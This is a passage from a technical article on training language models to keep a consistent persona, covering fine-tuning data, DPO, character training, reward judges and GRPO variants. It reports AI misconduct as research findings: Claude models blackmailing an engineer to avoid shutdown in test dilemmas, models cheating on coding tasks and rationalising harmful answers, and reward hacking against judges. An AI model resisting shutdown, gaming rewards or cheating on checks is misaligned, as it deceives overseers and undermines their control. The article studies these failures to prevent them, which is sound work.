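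Most of the gain from supervised fine-tuning did not require long conversations. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained on a mixture of synthetic data cut to different lengths. Training on the full conversations raised the win rate from 30.1% to 41.9%, while training on versions with only one user message raised it to 40.2%, and on versions with at most two, to 43.5%. The one-message version also lowered IFEval to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7, so the damage came from the new examples or the extra training, not from the length. On a second measure, which compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, the one-message version produced about two thirds of the gain from full conversations.

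TurnWise tests answer quality, not whether a model keeps a profile. Its related requests can be answered without details from earlier turns, whereas Marta's lines often depend on such details, so long examples could matter more for personas. The experiment still shows why a study of long dialogues needs a control group trained on shortened versions of the same data. Without one, a developer may pay for 100-turn dialogues when single exchanges would have provided the same benefit.

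### Histories the model did not write

In all this training, the text before Marta's next line is a fixed example, usually a good one, whereas in use it contains whatever the model has written. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how this mismatch arises. If the model would have written "my flatmate" where the example has "my sister", the loss penalizes the mistake, but the model still makes its next prediction from "my sister". Because it never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, it never learns to recover from them.

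Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much damage this can do:

$|S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{writer}}| \le R\,\left(H\varepsilon_1 + (H-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_H\right)$

$S_{\text{model}}$ is the expected total score for a conversation when the trained model writes the replies, and $S_{\text{writer}}$ is the same for whoever wrote the training data. $H$ is the number of replies and $R$ is the largest score for one reply. The term $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far the model's choice of reply $i$ differs from the writer's when both have the writer's history. A deviation can affect its own reply and every later one, so $\varepsilon_1$ is counted $H$ times and $\varepsilon_H$ once. If every $\varepsilon_i$ equals $\varepsilon$, the sum is $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, or 55$\varepsilon$ for 10 replies and 5,050$\varepsilon$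 for 100. This is a worst case, and a model that corrected itself after each lapse would do far better, but it has little chance to learn this from histories with few lapses.

The experimental support is indirect. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model on fixed histories and another on conversations it generated with a simulated user. The model trained on its own conversations did better on a maths tutoring task, with 89.3% accuracy compared with 85.0%, but worse on a document-editing task, scoring 26.1 compared with 33.8. Its document-editing score rose to 34.6 when the researchers trained the simulated user to behave more realistically. Learning from its own history can therefore help a model, but only if the simulated user is realistic. Both tasks had right answers, and neither model learnt by supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect for personas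 is unknown.

Many tests of supervised fine-tuning would not detect the problem, because they also supply the earlier turns. MIDI-Tuning's classifier scored replies that followed human-written dialogue, TurnWise used earlier replies by GPT-4, and the tests of ConsistentChat used reference replies. One exception is a smaller evaluation of MIDI-Tuning, in which the models talked to users simulated by ChatGPT and tried to steer the conversation towards a recommendation. Human annotators preferred the LLaMA model with MIDI-Tuning for consistency in 56.2% of comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the benefit remains when a model continues from its own replies.

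Careful data generation can make the mismatch worse. If a judge rewrites every lapse before the dialogue continues, the data contains no examples of recovering from one. A developer could deliberately keep some lapses by letting the model in training talk to a simulated user until the model breaks character, then having a stronger model or a human writer supply the next line. The loss would be computed only on that line. After the remark about the flatmate, for example, Marta might say, "Flatmate? Listen to me. My sister, I mean. Nobody lives here but me."

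Imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert, offers a precedent. Wang, Yuan and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that errors can grow with the square of the length of the task when the learner only copies, but in proportion to the length when the expert also corrects it in situations it has reached by itself. Neither the MIDI-Tuning nor the QuirkyMind experiments include such corrections. A developer who tries them should collect new lapses after each round of training, because the training will have removed some old mistakes and may have introduced others.

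## Training character and values with preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model a good reply to reproduce, but not the bad reply it might otherwise have written. A preference pair contains both. When Rui shows Marta his reckless business plan, the better reply might be "You would lose the flat, Rui" and the worse one "What a wonderful idea!" A common way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

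### Direct preference optimisation

DPO compares the model in training with a *reference model*, a copy that keeps the weights from before this training. The loss for one pair is

$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$

Here $x$ is the context, $y_c$ the better ("chosen") reply and $y_r$ the worse ("rejected") one. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model has to move further from the reference to reach the same loss when $\beta$ is smaller.

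The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is usually tiny, so logarithms are easier to handle. The table uses invented numbers for Marta's two replies, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Log-probability of honest reply | Log-probability of flattering reply | Value in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, outcome A | −15 | −20 | 15 | 0.20 |
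| After training, outcome B | −25 | −30 | 15 | 0.20 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms in the formula are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$. The flattering reply is about 22,000 times as likely as the honest one. In outcome A, the honest reply has gained 5 and the flattering one has lost 10, which makes the honest reply about 148 times as likely. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(1.5)$, or 0.20. The pair also affects the weights less than it did at the start, because the size of each adjustment is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

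Outcome B has the same loss, but the honest reply is less likely than before training. Both replies in the pair have lost probability to other replies, so Marta might change the subject instead. Adding a small amount of the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen reply makes this outcome less likely.

In the formula, $x$ can be a whole conversation as well as a single question. To train Marta's behaviour at turn 80, a developer can use her profile and the first 79 turns as $x$ and compare two possible next lines. The history can come from the model's own conversations, including its lapses, so that the model practises recovering from them, which it can't do with fixed, well-written dialogues.

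### Open Character Training

Anthropic added character training to its process with Claude 3 in 2024, according to a company post that Lambert quotes in his RLHF course. Companies have kept most of the details private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the personas, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, differ mainly in manner, but three are more about values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one gives harmful advice that looks helpful.

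The training has five steps:

1. The researchers write a *constitution*, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. With the constitution in its system prompt, it answers a mixture of general prompts and prompts designed to bring out each statement. The student, which is the small model in training, answers the same prompts without the constitution.
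3. DPO trains the student, with the teacher's replies as the chosen ones and the student's own as the rejected ones. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 and add the supervised loss on the chosen replies at a tenth of its usual weight.
4. The student writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, which produces 10,000 self-reflections. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself that has the same persona.
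5. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts completes the training.

The first half of the method resembles Ghost Attention but removes the instruction entirely instead of leaving it in the first message, so the student has to learn the persona as its default.

The pairs are easy to produce because a reply's label depends only on which model wrote it, so nobody has to rate them. But the teacher and the student differ in more than character. If the teacher also writes longer or better-informed replies, DPO will train the student towards those qualities too. A developer could avoid this by having the teacher write both replies, one with the constitution and one without.

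The self-reflections are meant to supply details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The conversations varied much more in wording than the self-reflections, and Maiya and colleagues found that including them improved the quality of the model's later replies. But both speakers have the same persona, so the student is not trained to stay in character with someone who has a different one.

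### Robustness, coherence and general ability

Maiya and colleagues first tested whether training had changed the models' preferences. In a system prompt, they gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge, GLM 4.5 Air, then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before this training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. Training also made the models choose opposing traits less often, although the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour. GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher, so it may be especially good at recognising traits expressed in its own style.

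In the second test, the researchers tried to break the persona by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a small classifier to identify the persona from the reply. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained models' personas were the easiest to identify.

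This is good evidence that the training changed the model's default, as intended, but weaker evidence that the persona can withstand pressure. When told to answer as its real self, a model with a sarcastic system prompt obeys by dropping the sarcasm, but a model that is sarcastic by default obeys by staying sarcastic.

In the third test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The history thus contained an out-of-character reply that the trained model could have imitated. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognising the persona in the second reply, where 1 is perfect classification. It also shows how often a model judge rated the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from other methods.

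| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised after DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised after full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than after DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The self-written texts clearly helped, although the experiment does not show why. The fully trained models received both more training and a different kind, and the experiment did not compare them with models trained on an equal amount of ordinary text in the same persona. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of these texts to find out. The advantage over a system prompt was small for Gemma, which they thought exaggerated prompted personas less than the other two models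 did.

None of these tests covered a long conversation. The only multi-turn test ended at the model's second reply (turn 4), although the researchers' own training conversations ran for ten turns. Recovering from one assistant-like reply is encouraging, but a model at turn 80 might have several dozen such replies in its history.

They tested only the three personas related to values on five standard benchmarks of general ability, and concluded that ability fell notably only for the misaligned one. Misaligned Llama's score on MMLU fell from 67.4 to 53.9, probably because its constitution tells it to give misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, also fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. The standard errors are only about 1.2, so this looks like a real loss, which is a problem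 for a persona that is supposed to tell hard truths. These two Qwen models also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Developers should therefore check each benchmark separately, because an average would hide changes like these.

### Meta's production models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved a much larger model, the one behind the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, the company built 15 generations of the model, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

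For each generation, trained annotators chatted with characters and mildly challenged them to see whether they would keep to their traits and instructions. At every turn, the annotator saw two possible replies, tagged any that violated the character description, and wrote a better one if both did. An annotator testing Marta might offer her tripe, Porto's best-known dish, and say that nobody from the city would refuse it. If one reply politely declines and the other accepts, they make a useful preference pair. If both accept, the annotator's rewrite can serve as the better reply.

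Most of this kind of preference data reached the chat model indirectly. Meta used it to train *reward models*, which score replies, with the loss

$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score for reply $y$ in context $x$. DPO uses the same formula, but replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so it needs no separate reward model. At Meta, the reward models chose the best of several replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and later supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. DPO came between these two stages, and Nie and colleagues describe it as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems. The data they list for it concerns safety, image generation and the general preferences from Llama 3.1. CharacterFlywheel is therefore evidence that preference data can work in production, but it says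 little about DPO in particular.

Over the course of the project, instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8% and instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. These improvements cannot be attributed to any single step, because between generations Meta changed the training data, the reward models, the chat model and the loss used in reinforcement learning. The annotators' challenges may account for most of the improvement, or the model may have had more practice at following instructions of every kind. To isolate the effect of the challenges, a developer would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they used that data.

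An average over all replies also cannot show whether violations become more common late in a conversation. Meta did train on some long conversations. Their histories came from recently deployed versions of the model, so they included the kinds of mistakes it was likely to make. In reinforcement learning, however, the model wrote only the next reply to each fixed history and never had to continue the conversation after that reply.

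Meta mainly wanted people to use the characters more, which is a different goal from making the characters consistent. In week-long trials with randomly assigned users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did. Rui might well talk for longer to a Marta who praises his plan, so a company that trains for engagement has to measure character separately, as Meta did.

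Preference training went wrong in the twelfth generation of Meta's chat model. One reward model preferred the new model's replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. When Meta released the new model, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learnt to score well with the reward model in ways that people did not value. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also removes pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to prefer replies for those features. A developer who makes pairs from a teacher and a student could apply the same filter.

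### Carrying values into new situations

A developer can show Marta being honest about a business plan, but cannot write an example for every situation in which her honesty might matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem at Anthropic after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail him. Most of the training in good behaviour had used ordinary chat, but in these tests the model acted on its own with tools.

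The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three such dilemmas. They used supervised fine-tuning for these experiments, so the results can inform what the training examples should contain but not which training method to choose.

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 | 15% |
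| The same kind, with more explanation of the model's values | 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 | About 1% |

Training the model to copy the right action helped surprisingly little. For the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples an instruction about values, then deleted that instruction before training. This made the examples more likely to include the ethical reasons for behaving well.

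The advice data had less than a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas and worked as well, although it contained only chats in which the user had to make the difficult decision. Its quality depended heavily on the last preparation step, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. In the chosen reply, a developer who writes preference pairs for Marta should probably have her explain why the plan worries her, not just refuse to praise it.

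Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic was using for RLHF, and the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model was not good at judging how an AI should behave in such dilemmas. A preference pair is only useful if the person or model ranking the replies can recognise the better one.

The researchers then used an automated audit to look for misbehaviour in other kinds of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score of the experimental models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

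Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less optimistic seven months later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the effects of one dataset carried over but those of a more obvious choice did not. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which Claude has misbehaved, so it mostly sees cases where training did not carry over, though these are real failures that a fixed set of tests can miss.

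*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some further evidence for optimism. In the study, AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in multi-turn audits. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and values that are harder to measure may carry over less well.

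The same behaviour can follow from different values. Anthropic first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses, with one copy's documents basing it on affordability and the other's on loyalty to America. Both copies then had identical training on choosing those cheeses, but each generalised to the value in its own documents. Pairs in which Marta chooses beans over steak are ambiguous in the same way, because she might dislike the taste of steak or object to killing animals. A developer can resolve the ambiguity with pairs in which the two reasons lead to different choices, such as whether Marta would buy a leather bag.

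A test of whether a value has carried over should use a different kind of situation, not just new wording. If all of Marta's training pairs are about money, a tester could ask her about a friend's health, or ask her to write Rui a reference for a bank loan. The reference is the harder test because she has to act honestly instead of just talking about honesty.

### Character under later training

Developers often continue to train a model after giving it a character. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitutional documents and good examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it had a similar aim to the earlier training.

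Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how character training holds up when later training rewards behaviour that conflicts with it. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on one of three constitutions with the same five rules, using documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first constitution stated the rules without a reason, the second said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third based them on a value, loyalty to America. Further reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The three constitutions held up about equally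 well, so basing the rules on a value gave no clear extra protection. The character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

The character did partly survive outside the behaviour that the new training rewarded. When the researchers instead rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learnt to cheat on those tasks, but they still cheated on written tasks about half as often as the original model. A taste for certain cheeses, also in the constitutions, mostly survived both kinds of training. The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose it. The study used one 20-billion-parameter model and trained it only once on each constitution, so it could easily have missed a modest difference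 between the constitutions.

Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped. The two results seem to conflict, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Reasons can help a model decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation but still fail to preserve its behaviour when training rewards the opposite thousands of times. The value in the third constitution was also an odd basis for honesty or avoiding harm, and a more natural one might have held up better.

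Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution during the later training helped only a little. It reduced harmful answers to 65% after 120 steps and did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks. A developer who wants to keep Marta blunt should check whether any later stage rewards agreeable replies, and change that reward if so. Doing the character training last avoids the problem. Maiya and colleagues did this by starting from finished chat models, but the character tests still need to be repeated after any further training.

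## Building and checking a consistency reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies throughout training, and each needs a score almost immediately. Human annotators couldn't keep up, so for a profile like Marta's, a model judge usually assigns this score, called the *consistency reward*. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, including any the judge scored highly by mistake, so a developer has to test the judge as carefully as the model.

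### From a verdict to a number

The judge receives the profile, the reply and sometimes the conversation so far, with instructions on what counts as a violation. It writes a short explanation and a verdict, and software converts the verdict into a number.

Abdulhai and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as their judge. Its prompt contains a one-sentence description of the scene, the speaker's background and a single line of dialogue. They instruct the judge to write one sentence on the intention behind the line, then YES if the line contradicts the background or NO if it fits. A NO scores 1 and a YES scores 0, and the average over the lines is the prompt-to-line score.

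The wording of this prompt can lead to errors because it allows both answers for some lines. The judge should answer YES if the line contradicts the background or its intention does not fit, and NO if the line fits or its intention does. Suppose Marta says, "My flatmate and I cook beans every Friday." The flatmate is a false fact, so the judge should answer YES, but the intention to talk about simple cooking suits her, so the judge should also answer NO.

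A judge can also easily confuse a YES that means "this is a violation" with one that means "this fits". In a printed lesson about Zeus, the student is supposed to connect ideas from different subjects. The judge describes all five of the student's lines as fitting but ends three of its explanations with YES, so the conversation scores 0.4. A lesson about Napoleon has the opposite error. The student is supposed to propose real-world case studies and never does. The judge says that three of the five lines contradict the profile but never writes YES, so the conversation scores a perfect 1.0.

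Training uses only the number, so a correct explanation does not make up for a wrong verdict. Labels such as CONSISTENT and CONTRADICTS are harder to confuse than numbers. The judge should also quote the profile statement that the line contradicts, which makes the judge's mistakes easier to find. If the software cannot find a verdict, it should ask the judge again. In each of the two lessons, one explanation has no verdict, and the scores imply that the software counted it as a pass.

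Some developers may prefer a separate verdict for each statement in the profile. They should not average these verdicts, because with 30 statements, a reply that flatly contradicts only one would still score 29/30, or 0.97. Using the lowest verdict as the score gives that reply 0.

### A scale or a comparison

A scale can separate a slightly gushing reply from one that invents a flatmate, but judges score inconsistently. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same reply may score 0.8 on one reading and 0.7 or 0.9 on the next.

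Small errors like this can have large effects in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same context, and GRPO converts each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four equally good replies score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 because the judge happened to score the last one too high. That reply gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1.

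Yes-or-no verdicts avoid these small random differences, but when every reply in a group passes, there are no differences to learn from.

Ye and colleagues instead show the judge the whole group of 16 replies and have it score them against each other. This raised the judge's agreement with people by up to 20%. On CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark with a top score of 5, models trained on these scores averaged only 0.04 to 0.08 points more than models trained on scores given to each reply separately.

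Comparing replies also cannot show that all of them are bad. If all 16 replies contradict Marta's profile by mentioning a flatmate, the most charming one still wins. A developer could first reject every reply that contradicts the profile, then compare only the rest.

### One line or the whole dialogue

Scoring each line separately shows which lines training should change. Scoring a whole dialogue can reveal problems that no single line contains, such as a character making the same remark ten times, but one score for 50 lines doesn't show which lines caused the problem. For training, the best compromise is usually to give the judge the profile and the conversation history but have it score only the latest line.

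Giving the judge the history with every line takes more compute. Suppose the profile has 300 tokens, each turn has 40, and Marta speaks 50 times in 100 turns. The judge processes 17,000 tokens if it gets each of her lines with only the profile, about 117,000 if it also gets the history each time, and 4,300 if it processes the profile and the whole dialogue once. Software that stores the processed history between requests can avoid much of the repeated work.

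Giving the judge the conversation history is worth the extra compute. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with a reward for sounding human. When they trained the judge on sentences without context, the chatbot produced replies that sounded human but did not make sense in the conversation. They then added examples in which they replaced the user's last message with one from another dialogue, so the judge had to check whether the reply still followed.

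Whole dialogues are more useful for evaluation. Ye and colleagues have two models play the same character with the same simulated user, then ask a judge which conversation is better. Each model continues from its own earlier replies, so mistakes can accumulate.

### Agreement with people

Percentage agreement can make a useless judge look good. Suppose two annotators independently mark a random 85% of lines as consistent. They will agree on 74.5% of lines, because $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. A judge that marks every line as consistent will agree with each annotator on 85%, and so appear more reliable than they do.

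*Kappa* corrects for this:

$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The random annotators and the judge that passes everything both get about 0. Two careful annotators who agreed on 90% of these lines would get 0.61. Fleiss' kappa, the version that Abdulhai and colleagues use, extends the idea to more than two raters.

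The researchers compared their judge with 30 annotators on 75 questions about lines of dialogue. The annotators rated each line from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent.

| Task | Measure | Judge–human agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Prompt-to-line | 74.55 | 0.504 |
| Casual chat | Line-to-line | 94.32 | 0.470 |
| Casual chat | Question-answer | 49.60 | 0.504 |
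| Education | Prompt-to-line | 90.00 | 0.697 |
| Education | Line-to-line | 89.77 | 0.713 |
| Education | Question-answer | 71.86 | 0.459 |
| Mental health | Prompt-to-line | 88.18 | 0.453 |
| Mental health | Line-to-line | 89.77 | 0.671 |
| Mental health | Question-answer | 78.18 | 0.444 |

The paper's tables give an average agreement of 80.03% and an average kappa of 0.552 between the judge and the annotators. Among the annotators themselves, the averages are 72.91% and 0.303. The paper's text gives lower figures for the same comparisons, with 76.73% and 0.400 for the judge and 69.16% and 0.063 for the annotators, and does not explain the difference. The tables are the better source because they include the individual results, although the nine rows above average 80.7% and 0.546 rather than the reported 80.03% and 0.552.

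The 49.6% agreement on question-answer consistency in casual chat is about what random labeling would produce. The kappa of 0.504 beside it cannot have been calculated from the same labels. With two possible labels, Fleiss' kappa assumes at least 50% agreement by chance, so 49.6% would give a value below 0. The two columns must come from different calculations, which makes it hard to know how much to trust the other kappas.

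The annotators saw the conversation, but the prompt-to-line judge was given only the line. Some of their disagreements may come from this difference in context rather than from how well each judged the line.

The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.213 for casual chat, 0.242 for education and 0.259 for mental health. A better judge cannot fix that if the profile doesn't settle the answer, as when Henry's profile didn't establish whether he would admit a fear.

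Choosing between two plausible replies is harder for judge models than spotting a contradiction. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judge models pick the reply that people preferred. On role consistency, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 66.9% and GPT-5 scored 66.2%. The best general-purpose reward model scored 70.4%, and some of the others did worse than guessing. RoleRM, which the researchers trained on human rankings of role-play replies, scored 80.3% with only 8 billion parameters.

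The percentages are all consistent with a test of 71 pairs, so a gap of a few points means little. RoleRM was also trained on rankings that used much the same criteria as the test, and newer general models may do better. Still, a developer with a few thousand human rankings should consider training a small judge instead of assuming that the largest model will be best.

### Rewards that code can check

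Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, avoid a model judge during training. Their model reasons before it replies, and in its reasoning it must name which of ten elements of the character matters now, such as knowledge, style or worldview, and describe it. Code then compares the result with reference answers to give three rewards:

- $R_{\text{focus}}$ is 1 if the named element exactly matches the reference label and 0 otherwise.
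- $R_{\text{focus\_attr}}$ measures how many words the description shares with a reference description. It uses BLEU-1, a measure from machine translation that counts matching single words.
- $R_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the reply itself overlaps with a reference reply.

Some characters earn high scores more easily than others. The method therefore sorts the characters into seven groups and adjusts each type of reward by its running mean and variance for the group:

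$z_{g,k} = \frac{r_k - m_{g,k}}{\sqrt{v_{g,k} + \epsilon}}, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k z_{g,k}$

Here $g$ is the group, $k$ the type of reward, $m$ the running mean, $v$ the running variance, $w_k$ the weight of the reward and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero.

These checkable rewards are easy to compute and repeatable, but they can be wrong. BLEU-1 gives "She never eats beans but likes meat" a perfect score against "She never eats meat but likes beans" because the two sentences contain the same words. A model can also name the right trait in its reasoning and then ignore it in the reply. Only $R_{\text{ref}}$ scores the reply, and it may give a good answer a low score for using different words from the reference.

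Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 650 examples from CharacterBench and then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Average score | Accuracy of facts | One measure of attribute consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.726 | 2.356 | 4.631 |
| Full method | 3.832 | 2.688 | 4.544 |
| Without adjustment by group | 3.804 | 2.556 | 4.875 |
| Without the focus reward | 3.777 | 2.419 | 4.694 |
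| Without the reference reward | 3.774 | 2.300 | 4.775 |

The focus and reference rewards each account for about half of the gain, and the adjustment matters less. They mainly help the model get facts right. Every reduced version did better than the full one on the measure of attribute consistency in the last column, but worse on the benchmark's other measure of attribute consistency. The differences are so small that a developer would need repeated training runs to know which are real.

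### Separating task from style

In May 2026, the same researchers proposed changing how training uses these rewards. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) responds to a weakness in GRPO. If every reply in a group answers the question but none sounds like the character, GRPO still gives the best one a positive advantage. Over time, this teaches the model a generic voice.

CRPO therefore splits the reward in two. It compares the task score with the other replies in the group, because some questions are harder than others. It compares the style score with the character's own past average, because the profile stays the same whatever the question:

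$A_i^{\text{task}} = \frac{R_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_G}{\sigma_G + \epsilon}, \qquad A_i^{\text{style}} = \frac{R_i^{\text{style}} - \bar{\mu}_c}{\bar{\sigma}_c + \epsilon}$

$A_i = \lambda A_i^{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda) A_i^{\text{style}}$

The subscript $G$ refers to the group of replies and $c$ to the character, while $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose four of Marta's replies have style scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and her past scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Normalizing within the group gives the two better replies an advantage of +1. Normalizing against her past scores gives them −2 and the other two −2.5, so the style part of the reward pushes the model away from all four.

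The method also gives each group an example of what to avoid, called an "anchor", which is a reply the model writes without the character's instructions. It makes smaller updates when the model barely distinguishes an in-character reply from a generic one, and allows larger updates for characters that are hard to learn.

The average CharacterBench scores for Qwen3-8B show which parts matter:

| Version | Average score |
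|---|---|
| Before training | 3.701 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 3.829 |
| Full CRPO | 4.043 |
| Without the adaptive part | 3.962 |
| Without the generic reply | 3.942 |
| Without separate task and style | 3.811 |

The separation matters most, because without it the other two parts leave the model no better than ordinary GRPO. It is less clear why the separation works. The paper also describes comparing the style scores within the group after adding the generic reply. Taken literally, this step would cancel the comparison with the character's past, because subtracting one number from every score and dividing by another does not change the scores' relative positions.

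The full method also lowered the engagement score from 3.270 to 3.130 and the score for sounding human from 3.445 to 3.300, declines that a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

The 650 training examples for CRPO came from CharacterBench too, but CRPO also raised the average on SocialBench, which it was not trained on, from 0.769 to 0.802. Character-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same benchmark from 0.727 to 0.769.

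### How a model can exploit the reward

A model exploits a reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers have seen some of the likely shortcuts during training, while others remain predictions.

| Shortcut | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing one judge's taste | Marta ends every reply with a phrase the judge happens to favour. | Observed, but not with a reward for keeping a persona |
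| Ignoring the conversation | Marta makes a dry remark that has nothing to do with Rui's question. | Observed with a reward for sounding human |
| Vague replies | "Thank you for sharing that, Rui." | Expected; a persona judge has given such replies full marks |
| Restating the profile | "As a widow who lives alone in Porto, I will have the beans." | Expected; untrained models already do it |

Zhang and colleagues saw the first shortcut when they used leading models to judge whether a person had written each reply. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange.

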